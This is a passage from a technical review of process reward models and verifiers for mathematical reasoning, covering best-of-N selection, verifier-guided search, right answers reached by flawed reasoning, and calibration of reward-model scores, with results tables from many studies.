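Training a model to choose among sampled solutions goes back at least to Cobbe and colleagues (2021). Brown and colleagues (2024) compared three selection methods with coverage at much larger sample sizes: majority vote, best-of-N with the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and a vote weighted by that model's scores.

On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the most improved of the three selection methods went from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy. The extra samples included correct solutions to about 15% more of the problems, but the selection methods found almost none of them. A good PRM might have done better, because ArmoRM, the reward model used, scores whole solutions and wasn't built specifically for mathematics. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on human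 labels gained from extra samples, most of all on the hardest fifth of problems.

Majority voting stops improving for a different reason, which is that a rare correct answer gets fewer votes than the generator's most common wrong answer. If the generator gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong one 5% of the time, a thousand samples contain about 10 votes for the right answer and 50 for the wrong one. A score-weighted vote would reverse that result only if the correct solutions had an average score more than five times that of the wrong ones. The right answer could still win a plain vote at 1% if no single wrong answer reached 1%.

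*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its system, Weaver, combines the verdicts of many reward models, including PRMs, and of prompted language models. The paper compares Weaver with coverage at 100 samples per question, using two Llama generators.

| Generator and test | Average pass@1 | Weaver | Coverage | Gap between Weaver and coverage |
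|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 49.9% | 80.0% | 99.2% | 19.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA Diamond | 28.3% | 47.1% | 95.2% | 48.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU Pro | 46.6% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 29.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 78.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 5.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 8.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 1.8 points |

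The gap is far larger for the smaller generator. That generator is right less often, and its verifiers had at most 8 billion parameters, while the larger generator's had up to 72 billion. The table doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Even with the larger generator, a single reward model did much worse than Weaver. The top-ranked reward model on a standard leaderboard scored 78.2% on MATH500 when choosing among 100 samples, practically the same as taking the first sample.

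Coverage is also a misleading target for the last two tests, which are multiple-choice. Guessing blindly among the four options of a GPQA question would almost certainly produce the right answer within 100 tries. The 8-billion-parameter generator probably has higher coverage on GPQA than the 70-billion one because its answers are more scattered. Much of the smaller generator's 48-point gap may therefore consist of lucky guesses, with no sound reasoning for a verifier to recognise.

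These averages mix easy and hard questions, but the published figures allow a rough estimate for the hard ones alone. On GPQA, the larger generator was right less than 10% of the time on 36.8% of the questions, including 19% on which none of its 100 samples was right. That leaves about 18% of the questions with a few correct samples among many wrong ones. Even if Weaver answered every easier question correctly, those would account for only 63.2 points of its 72.1% score, so at least 8.9 points must have come from that 18%. Weaver therefore selected a correct answer on at least half of those hard questions.

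So good selection is possible when correct answers are rare, at least on multiple-choice questions. Some of the large verifiers may have been able to answer the questions themselves, in which case they only had to pick out the right option when it appeared. The result also depended heavily on which verifiers Saad-Falcon and colleagues kept. When they kept all of them, including those that approved almost everything or almost nothing, the GPQA score was only 52.0%.

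Competition mathematics was harder for Weaver. Llama 3.1 8B was right less than 10% of the time on 72% of the AIMO 2024 problems, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble picking a correct answer because there were so few.

### Search can discard every valid path

A PRM can also score a solution while the generator is still writing it. In step-by-step beam search, the generator writes several first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the few with the highest scores. The generator then writes several continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This should help on hard problems, because the generator uses less compute on attempts that have already gone wrong.

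The search selects among partial solutions at every step, and if the PRM ranks all the promising ones too low at any step, the search drops them for good. If a promising path has a 95% chance of being kept at each step, its chance of being kept through ten steps is about 60%. At 90% per step, that chance falls to about 35%. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes this problem as error amplification, in which seemingly harmless verifier errors build up during generation until the search fails.

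*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on the problems in each benchmark's training set. The verifiers were a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels and an outcome value model, which learns from final answers but scores partial solutions by their chance of success.

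The table shows results for DeepSeekMath on MATH500, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Each figure is the coverage of search minus the coverage of repeated sampling, in percentage points, when both produce the same number of complete solutions.

| Level | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
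| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

With one complete solution, search outperforms repeated sampling at every difficulty level, though by only 2.5 points on the hardest problems with the PRM. With 32 solutions, search does worse at every level, by 37.8 points on the hardest problems. This deficit grows steadily with difficulty for the value model, but for the PRM it grows up to level 4 and then shrinks slightly. Repeated sampling presumably has lower coverage at level 5, which would limit how far search can fall behind.

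Search fell behind repeated sampling in both cases, even though it used more computation. The generator wrote eight candidate steps for each partial solution the search kept, so a search that ended with 32 solutions had considered up to 256 candidates at each step.

These figures measure coverage, so they don't show which method would give a user the better final answer, since the user still has to choose one of the 32 solutions. Repeated sampling may produce more correct solutions but also many more wrong ones, and a reward model may fail to find the correct ones. Search removes the solutions that the PRM scores badly, so it could still give better accuracy after selection. But the PRM has already scored the remaining solutions well, so it may not help much in choosing among them. For tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs, coverage is the right measure, and search's lower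 coverage is a real disadvantage.

To find out why search with the value model failed on some problems, Yu and colleagues checked whether each partial solution could still lead to the right answer. They counted a partial solution as valid if any of 16 rollouts on MATH, or any of four on GSM8K, reached the right answer. On MATH, they attributed 80% of the failures with DeepSeekMath and 77% with Mistral to selection, meaning that valid partial solutions existed at some step but the search kept none of them. In the other failures, the generator had produced no valid partial solution at some step. They ran this analysis only for the value model, though they expect similar results for the PRM.

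Rollouts can reach the right answer by luck or by repairing a mistake, as they do when researchers use them to label training data. Some of these "valid" partial solutions may therefore have contained errors that the value model correctly penalized, so the 80% figure is probably too high. Even so, the search discarded paths that could have led to the correct answers it was meant to find.

Yu and colleagues gave the verifiers more candidate first steps, up to 256, which raised the chance that at least one was valid. But the chance that the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Failures were most common at steps where few candidates were valid, which is usual at the edge of the generator's ability.

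Yu and colleagues found that the *Math-Shepherd* labels were noisy and that some were missing, and suggest this as one reason the PRM did worse than the value model. A PRM with better labels might lose less. When Yu and colleagues left level-5 problems out of training, the value model's deficit on those problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points, while the PRM's hardly changed, at 39.1.

They also tried choosing the partial solutions partly at random, with better-scored ones more likely to survive. On MATH, the search then kept a valid path more often than when it always took the partial solutions the value model scored highest. The gain was 2.8 percentage points when the scores had a strong influence on the choice and 6.1 points when the choice was close to random. One likely reason is that the top-scored partial solutions resemble one another, so if one contains a convincing mistake, the others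 often do too.

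## Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

Coverage figures, such as the 98.4% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached on 128 MATH problems, count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the answer key. The reasoning can still be wrong, and on hard problems it often is. Some of the right answers that best-of-N fails to pick therefore come from solutions that a good PRM should reject.

### How a flawed argument reaches the right answer

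Wang and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The expression $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1, and the model has to work out how large $|a|+|b|+|c|$ can be. The answer is 17.

The model's solution calls the quadratic $f(x)$ and notes that $f(0)$, $f(\tfrac12)$ and $f(1)$ all lie between −1 and 1. It then assumes that $f(0)=1$, $f(\tfrac12)=-1$ and $f(1)=1$. Solving for the coefficients gives $a=8$, $b=-8$ and $c=1$, whose absolute values add up to 17. The solution checks that $8x^2-8x+1$ stays between −1 and 1 on the whole interval and concludes that 17 is the maximum.

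That check only shows that 17 is possible. Nothing in the solution rules out a larger total or explains the choice of those three values. If the model had assumed that $f$ equals 1 at all three points, it would have found the constant polynomial 1, which also satisfies the condition, and a "maximum" of 1. The missing argument is short. For any such quadratic,

$$a=2f(0)-4f(\tfrac12)+2f(1),\qquad b=-3f(0)+4f(\tfrac12)-f(1),\qquad c=f(0).$$

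Since each value of $f$ lies between −1 and 1, $|a|$ and $|b|$ are at most 8 and $|c|$ is at most 1, so the total can't exceed 17.

A solution like this is hard for a PRM to reject because nearly every line is true. The algebra is right and the final polynomial is valid, but the solution leaves out an argument it needs.

The paper's other examples contain different flaws. In one, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct outlined a plan to derive, simplify and evaluate a formula for a counting problem. It never wrote the formula down, but its answer of 245 was right. In another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct needed the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

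In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted cases of flawed reasoning that led to right answers in solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained by rewarding right final answers. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. There were 22 numerical coincidences, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The model generalised from a few examples in 21 cases, relied on an unproven assumption in 18, and made a mistake that didn't affect the answer in 15.

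The remaining 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. One explanation is that the model can produce the answer without working it out. Mang and colleagues had the model answer with no working and found that its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Sixty-four random guesses at a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. They suspect that the model memorised some answers during training, though they say their evidence is only correlational.

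### What human graders found

Wang and colleagues had people check the reasoning of six open generators, three from the Llama family and three from Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100 problems from MATH, 100 from the olympiad-level Omni-MATH and all 90 from the 2022–2024 AIME. The study used best-of-N and score-weighted voting with a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, and two forms of tree search guided by a 7-billion-parameter PRM. For weighted voting, the graders read the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer.

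The graders marked a right-answer solution as flawed if it lacked an essential step, contained a logical or calculation error, or showed a misunderstanding of a concept or the problem. They could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Below, "flawed share" means the fraction of right-answer solutions that are flawed, which the paper calls its "false positive rate".

As the number of samples grew, accuracy generally rose under both automatic scoring and human checking, but the gap between them remained. Neither the reward model nor the tree searches removed the flawed solutions. With best-of-256, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct had a higher share of flawed solutions on harder benchmarks. On AIME, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher share than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

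The paper shows most of these rates only in charts, but ProcessBench provides comparable numbers. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 3.5% of its solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The share was higher on harder problems for every generator. The experts agreed less readily on flawed solutions than on sound ones, so discarding disputed solutions may have made these shares too low.

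Human checking reduced coverage more than it reduced best-of-N accuracy. On AIME, Wang and colleagues found a large gap between the two for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct under automatic scoring, and a smaller gap after graders rejected flawed solutions. This is expected if some right answers are lucky. Random guessing would hit the answer to an AIME problem at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time, and coverage counts a problem as solved if any try is right. Best-of-N returns a lucky guess only if it also has the highest score.

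Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the reasoning behind correct answers. With 1,024 samples per problem, their 4-billion-parameter model had a coverage of about 58% on the 2024 AIME. Coverage fell to 26.7% when a solution also had to pass the judge. The judge agreed well with human graders, but a single wrong approval is enough to count a problem as solved, so the true figure could be lower.

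Wang and colleagues note that they didn't test models that reason at length before answering or methods in which a model revises its own work, and that they could afford human checking only on small sets of problems.

### Why grade-school solutions looked sound

Brown and colleagues reached a more reassuring result. They tested whether rare correct samples contain reasoning that a verifier could recognise, or only nonsense followed by a lucky answer. They graded 105 solutions with correct final answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to GSM8K problems, three per problem, and grouped them by the model's pass@1 on the problem.

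| Pass@1 | Solutions graded | Sound | Flawed | Answer key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Over 90% of the solutions were sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. The three solutions in the last column are all for one problem about bets on horse races. The answer key calculates one loss as 1.5 times $10 when it should be 1.5 times $11, so a solution can match it only by making a mistake. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched it in 10,000 attempts, while the weaker 8-billion-parameter model matched it at least three times.

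The type of problem probably explains most of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. ProcessBench agrees with them on GSM8K, where it also reports that a low share of correct answers come from flawed reasoning. Grade-school problems ask for a number that is hard to get without doing a chain of simple calculations. Competition problems often ask for a maximum or for every function with some property, and a model can guess the answer from a few cases without proving anything. Also, a GSM8K problem with a low pass@1 is hard for a small model but may not need a difficult argument.

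The sample is small as well. Without the problem that has the wrong answer key, the hardest group has 12 solutions to four problems, and one of the 12 is flawed. Even if the 12 were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the flawed share would run from below 1% to about 38%, which includes the shares on MATH and OlympiadBench.

Even when the arithmetic is simple, a model can reach right answers through flawed reasoning on problems longer than those it trained on. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model, with 124 million parameters, on artificial grade-school maths problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. On problems as long as those in training, nearly all right answers had valid solutions. On the longest test problems, which needed 23 operations compared with at most 15 in training, the model was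 right 58% of the time, but 31.6% of its right answers had invalid solutions. More than half of these invalid solutions contained no arithmetic or formatting mistake but calculated a quantity from the wrong inputs.

Some of these matches were probably luck, since always answering zero would score about 15% on these problems. The checker also rejects a step that uses a wrong quantity whose value happens to be right.

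### Reasoning models

Newer studies cover models that reason at length, which Wang and colleagues left out. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those solutions (49.6%) had sound reasoning throughout. None of the 13 solutions with right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems had sound reasoning throughout.

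The share of right answers with flawed reasoning also varies a lot between models with similar scores. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges who had competed at or near IMO level graded full solutions to recent competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's accuracy by only about 8% but o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. The judges had guidelines on which omissions to tolerate, and when two judges graded the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time.

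Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested more recent models on 79 hard physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 154 solutions with right answers, and 24 of them (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the mistake was in an approach the model abandoned or a step it later repaired. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a calculation error too small to change the answer. Only two solutions, about 1% of the 154, lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question asked whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. A model answered "down" because the *amplitude* falls, but the answer was right only because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency.

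Whether the flawed share is 16% or 1% therefore depends on whether a harmless false statement counts. How omissions are treated matters just as much. Yeadon et al. didn't mark a plausible claim as false because its justification was incomplete, so the solution that found 17 would probably have passed, but it fails under the rules that Wang et al. and Zheng et al. used. Some of the gap between 1% and 50% must come from these differences in marking rules, and some from better models and different questions. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists and a pair of language models, working separately, agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake, and the lead author settled the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

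### What this does to comparisons of PRMs

Best-of-N tests usually score a PRM by whether the solutions it picks have the right final answer. Suppose a test has 100 problems with eight samples each. For 70 problems, at least one sample is fully sound. For another 10, one sample has the right answer but flawed reasoning. For the last 20, every answer is wrong.

A PRM that judged reasoning perfectly would pick a sound solution to 70 of the problems. On the next 10, where only flawed solutions reach the right answer, it would reject all eight samples. Choosing among them at random would give the right answer on about one of the 10 problems, for a total score of 71. A PRM that ignored the reasoning and only recognised right answers would score 80, ranking higher because it picks flawed solutions with right answers. This bias is greatest on problems the generator rarely solves, since their samples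 are least likely to include a sound solution.

The Qwen team found signs of this bias in its own work. Its PRM trained on rollout labels beat the one trained on human labels in best-of-8 selection but was much worse at finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues then tested PRMs only on ProcessBench solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. The table shows how often each PRM identified the mistake, next to its average best-of-8 accuracy over seven benchmarks.

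| PRM | Mistakes identified, OlympiadBench (161 solutions) | Mistakes identified, Omni-MATH (259 solutions) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | 4.3% | 1.2% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 14.3% | 13.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 31.7% | 28.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 48.4% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 62.7% | 64.5% | 69.3% |

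The PRMs in the first and third rows share a base model but were trained on different data. The one trained on human labels identified over 20 times as many of the mistakes on Omni-MATH, yet its best-of-8 accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points higher. Best-of-8 accuracy therefore barely reflects how well a PRM finds mistakes, which is what PRMs are supposed to do. The PRMs in the last two rows did best on both measures, so the two goals don't have to conflict.

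Zhang and colleagues conclude that some PRMs have come to behave like outcome reward models. For four open PRMs, including Skywork-PRM-7B and the original Math-Shepherd model, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score has the most influence on a solution's overall score when step scores are combined by minimum or product. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N. Rollout labels could have the same effect without this tuning, because they estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from each step, and in a wrong solution that chance is normally lowest once the solution has committed to its answer.

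Final-answer scoring also distorts measured error rates. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, 51.8% of solutions with correct final answers contain flawed reasoning, compared with 3.5% in the GSM8K part. A perfect verifier would reject these solutions, and final-answer scoring would count each rejection as a false negative. Some of the rise in false negatives that Zhou and colleagues measured on harder problems may therefore come from verifiers correctly rejecting flawed reasoning.

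Giving a verifier the answer key doesn't solve the problem. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for mistakes in their physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop that could be due to chance. In a further test, the researchers gave seven of the models a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of these solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the models had the true answer.

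Testing verifiers separately on solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids the bias. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, includes a subset containing only such solutions.

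## What calibration would be needed

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the solutions it scores at 0.9 are correct. A user could then keep those solutions, discard the lower-scoring ones and know roughly how often the kept solutions would be wrong. On hard problems, PRM scores are usually far too high. Researchers can lower them, but this improves selection only if the scores of wrong solutions fall further than those of correct ones.

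### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes. For $n$ predictions $r_i$, with an outcome $y_i$ of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-y_i)^2.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares groups of predictions instead. It sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction $\bar r_b$ and the share of successes $\bar y_b$. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it, $n_b$:

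$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar r_b-\bar y_b|.$$

Suppose a PRM scores five solutions at 0.9 and another five at 0.2. Three of the solutions at 0.9 are correct, and so is one of the solutions at 0.2. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same ten solutions.

| Scores | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.2 for five | 0.245 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 for five, 0.2 for five | 0.200 | 0 |
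| 0.4 for all ten | 0.240 | 0 |

Lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.6 removes the calibration error. Giving every solution a score of 0.4, the overall share that are correct, also removes it, but then the scores can't be used to choose between solutions.

The Brier score reflects part of this difference. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the overall success rate (0.24 here). Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates are from the overall rate. It is 0.04 for the scores in the first two rows and zero for the constant score.

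Two signals can have almost the same ECE and very different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers. The two signals' ECEs were 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The ECEs were computed on somewhat different sets of questions.

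### PRM scores compared with rollouts

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a PRM's score for a partial solution matches the generator's chance of finishing it correctly. The paper estimates that chance from rollouts and compares it with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The six generators have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and two of them, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, are distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The test problems come from MATH500 and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 60 problems between them.

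| Generator | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 ECE, before / after calibration | AIME pass@1 | AIME ECE, before / after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 / 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.24 / 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 / 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 / 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.10 / 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 / 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 / 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 / 0.08 |
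| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 / 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 / 0.07 |

Almost all of the error before calibration was overestimation. On MATH500 it was largest for the weakest generators, as one would expect if the PRM's scores depend little on which model is solving the problem. On AIME the order was nearly reversed, with the largest error for the strongest generator, R1-Qwen-7B. One possible reason is that a stronger generator's wrong steps look more convincing, as Zhou and colleagues found for whole solutions.

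### Lowering the scores with quantile regression

The "after" figures come from further training of the PRM, separately for each generator. Park and colleagues did this in four steps.

1. The generator writes eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set.
2. The same generator writes eight rollouts from every step of those solutions, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the training target for that step.
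3. The researchers replace the PRM's single score with three outputs, which predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. All three start out equal to the original score.
4. They train the new outputs, along with a small number of added weights inside the PRM, to predict the measured success rates.

The training loss is what turns each output into a percentile. If the target is $\tilde p$ and the output for percentile level $b$ is $\hat r$, the loss is

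$$b\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-b)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

For the 10th percentile, $b$ is 0.1, so predicting 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.18, and predicting 0.2 too low gives a loss of only 0.02. The loss is lowest when about 10% of the success rates lie below the prediction and 90% above it, so this output is a cautious estimate. The table above uses the 50th percentile.

Simpler methods did worse, especially on AIME. Temperature scaling, the best known of them, divides the log-odds of every score by one number, chosen to fit the calibration data. Dividing by 3 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.73, and dividing by 10 turns it into 0.57. No positive divisor can bring it below 0.5, because the log-odds stay positive, so temperature scaling can't bring the score close to a true success rate of 5%.

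Two other standard methods, isotonic regression and histogram binning, can move a score across 0.5, but they treat all problems alike. If steps scored 0.95 succeed 80% of the time on MATH, both methods would turn 0.95 into about 0.8 everywhere, including on AIME, where such steps might succeed 15% of the time. Park and colleagues explain that quantile regression can use the context, such as the type of question and how far the solution has got, so two steps with the same score can get different predictions.

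The fall from 0.51 to 0.07 on AIME is striking because the calibration data contained only MATH problems. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), reported less success. It proposed conditional optimal transport, which learns a map from the PRM's scores to a whole distribution of success rates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, this method reduced ECE from 0.77 to 0.42, and the team's own version of quantile regression reduced it to 0.43.

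They trained only a single layer on top of the PRM's stored representations, while Park and colleagues also changed weights inside the PRM, which may explain some of the gap. But the two papers report different errors even before calibration, 0.77 and 0.51, so their measurements aren't directly comparable. The good result on AIME may depend heavily on how the method is implemented.

Ma and colleagues also point out that success rates estimated from a few rollouts are unreliable near zero. With eight rollouts, a step with a 1% chance of success yields no successes 92% of the time, and a step with a 0.1% chance yields none 99% of the time. A PRM can learn from such data that both chances are low, but the data contains very little information about which is ten times higher.

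### Why the scores run high

A PRM learns from one generator's rollouts but often scores another generator's solutions. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use this to split its error in two. Let $r$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution, $q_1$ the chance that the generator behind the training labels would finish it correctly, and $q_2$ the same chance for the generator in use. Then

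$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

The term $r-q_1$ is the PRM's error in estimating how often the labelling generator succeeds from a step, and it should grow on unfamiliar problems. The term $q_1-q_2$ is the difference between the success rates of the labelling generator and the deployed one. If the PRM gives a step 0.70, but the labelling generator succeeds from it 60% of the time and the deployed generator 25% of the time, the total error is 0.45. The PRM's misjudgement accounts for 0.10 of this, and the change of generator accounts for 0.35.

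To separate the effects of unfamiliar problems and a different generator, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on problems with images, leaving out one set of geometry problems. With the same generator, the PRM's scoring errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problems but were much larger for the unseen geometry problems. When a weaker, 2-billion-parameter generator wrote the rollouts, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and the bias was larger for unfamiliar ones.

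Retraining on the same labels can't remove the part of the calibration error caused by changing the generator, because a PRM's input doesn't identify the generator that will continue the solution. Before the first step of an AIME problem, Llama 3.2 1B has a 0.4% chance of success on average and R1-Qwen-7B has a 14% chance, so a single score can't be right for both.

The labelling rule may add to the overestimation. If one success in eight rollouts is enough for a good label, a PRM that learned this rule perfectly would give a score of 0.57 to a step with a 10% chance of success. The labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also depended on whether a judge model rated each step as valid, so some scores that look overconfident as predictions of success may be reasonable as judgements of a step's validity.

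### Predicting how uncertain a score is

Two PRMs from 2026 attach a measure of uncertainty to their scores. BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced in May, predicts a distribution over the chance of success instead of a single value. The distribution is a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and concentration $\kappa$, which determines its width. Its standard deviation is

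$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A score of 0.5 with a concentration of 3 has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the true chance could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. With a concentration of 99, the standard deviation is 0.05.

An ordinary PRM is trained as if 4 successes in 16 rollouts meant the true chance of success was exactly 25%. BetaPRM instead predicts a distribution over that chance and is trained to make the observed count likely under it. An added penalty discourages high concentration where the distribution's mean is far from the observed share of successes. To choose among solutions, Li and colleagues average the step scores and subtract a penalty for the share of steps whose standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

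The BetaPRM tests used problems with images, and InternVL2.5-8B generated 16 samples per problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM scored 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model used for both. The hardest benchmark was OlympiadBench, where a single attempt succeeded 8.7% of the time.

| Base model of the PRM | Ordinary PRM, OlympiadBench | BetaPRM, OlympiadBench |
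|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 17.3% |

The percentages fit a test set of 150 problems, so the largest gain is about six problems.

Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling. Their procedure stops once a pessimistic estimate for the leading solution is higher than an optimistic estimate for every other one. Otherwise it draws more samples by rewriting a promising solution from a doubtful step. It used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 and scored 0.7 to 2 points higher. Without the stopping rule, it never scored higher than best-of-16, and Li and colleagues suggest that the extra candidates distract an imperfect PRM. However, the rule tests only whether the leading solution is clearly ahead of the others, so the procedure can still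 stop early and return a wrong solution when every candidate is wrong.

BayesianPRM, published by Qiao and colleagues in October, uses 20 scoring layers on top of one shared model. A small additional network, trained on held-out data, sets the weight of each layer at each step. To counter overestimation, the method then multiplies each layer's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is that layer's score, so layers with lower scores count for more.

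This second adjustment also penalises disagreement between layers. If two equally weighted layers both give 0.85, the result is 0.85. If one gives 0.90 and the other 0.80, the average is still 0.85, but the lower score gets about 88% of the weight, so the result is 0.81. BayesianPRM can therefore change which solution ranks first, and so can BetaPRM.

The table gives averages over four benchmarks of problems with images. InternVL3-8B generated 16 samples per problem for every method except the single attempt.

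| Method | ECE | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 51.79% | 29.93% |
| Majority vote | – | 54.32% | 33.22% |
| Ordinary PRM | 0.257 | 54.96% | 32.57% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 55.65% | 34.31% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 56.50% | 35.86% |

BayesianPRM has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and the highest accuracy, but better calibration doesn't always come with higher accuracy. BetaPRM selects better than the ordinary PRM despite being worse calibrated. In a separate test, Qiao and colleagues labelled the held-out data with rollouts from InternVL3-8B, the generator in use. BayesianPRM's ECE was 0.126, about a third lower than quantile regression's 0.187, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 56.75% compared with 56.01%.

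These gains are real but small, and even on MathVision, the hardest of the four benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy is 30%. Qiao and colleagues don't report results separately for problems the generator rarely solves. They also note that their correction only lowers scores and that its best strength varies between datasets.

### Calibrated scores that can't choose

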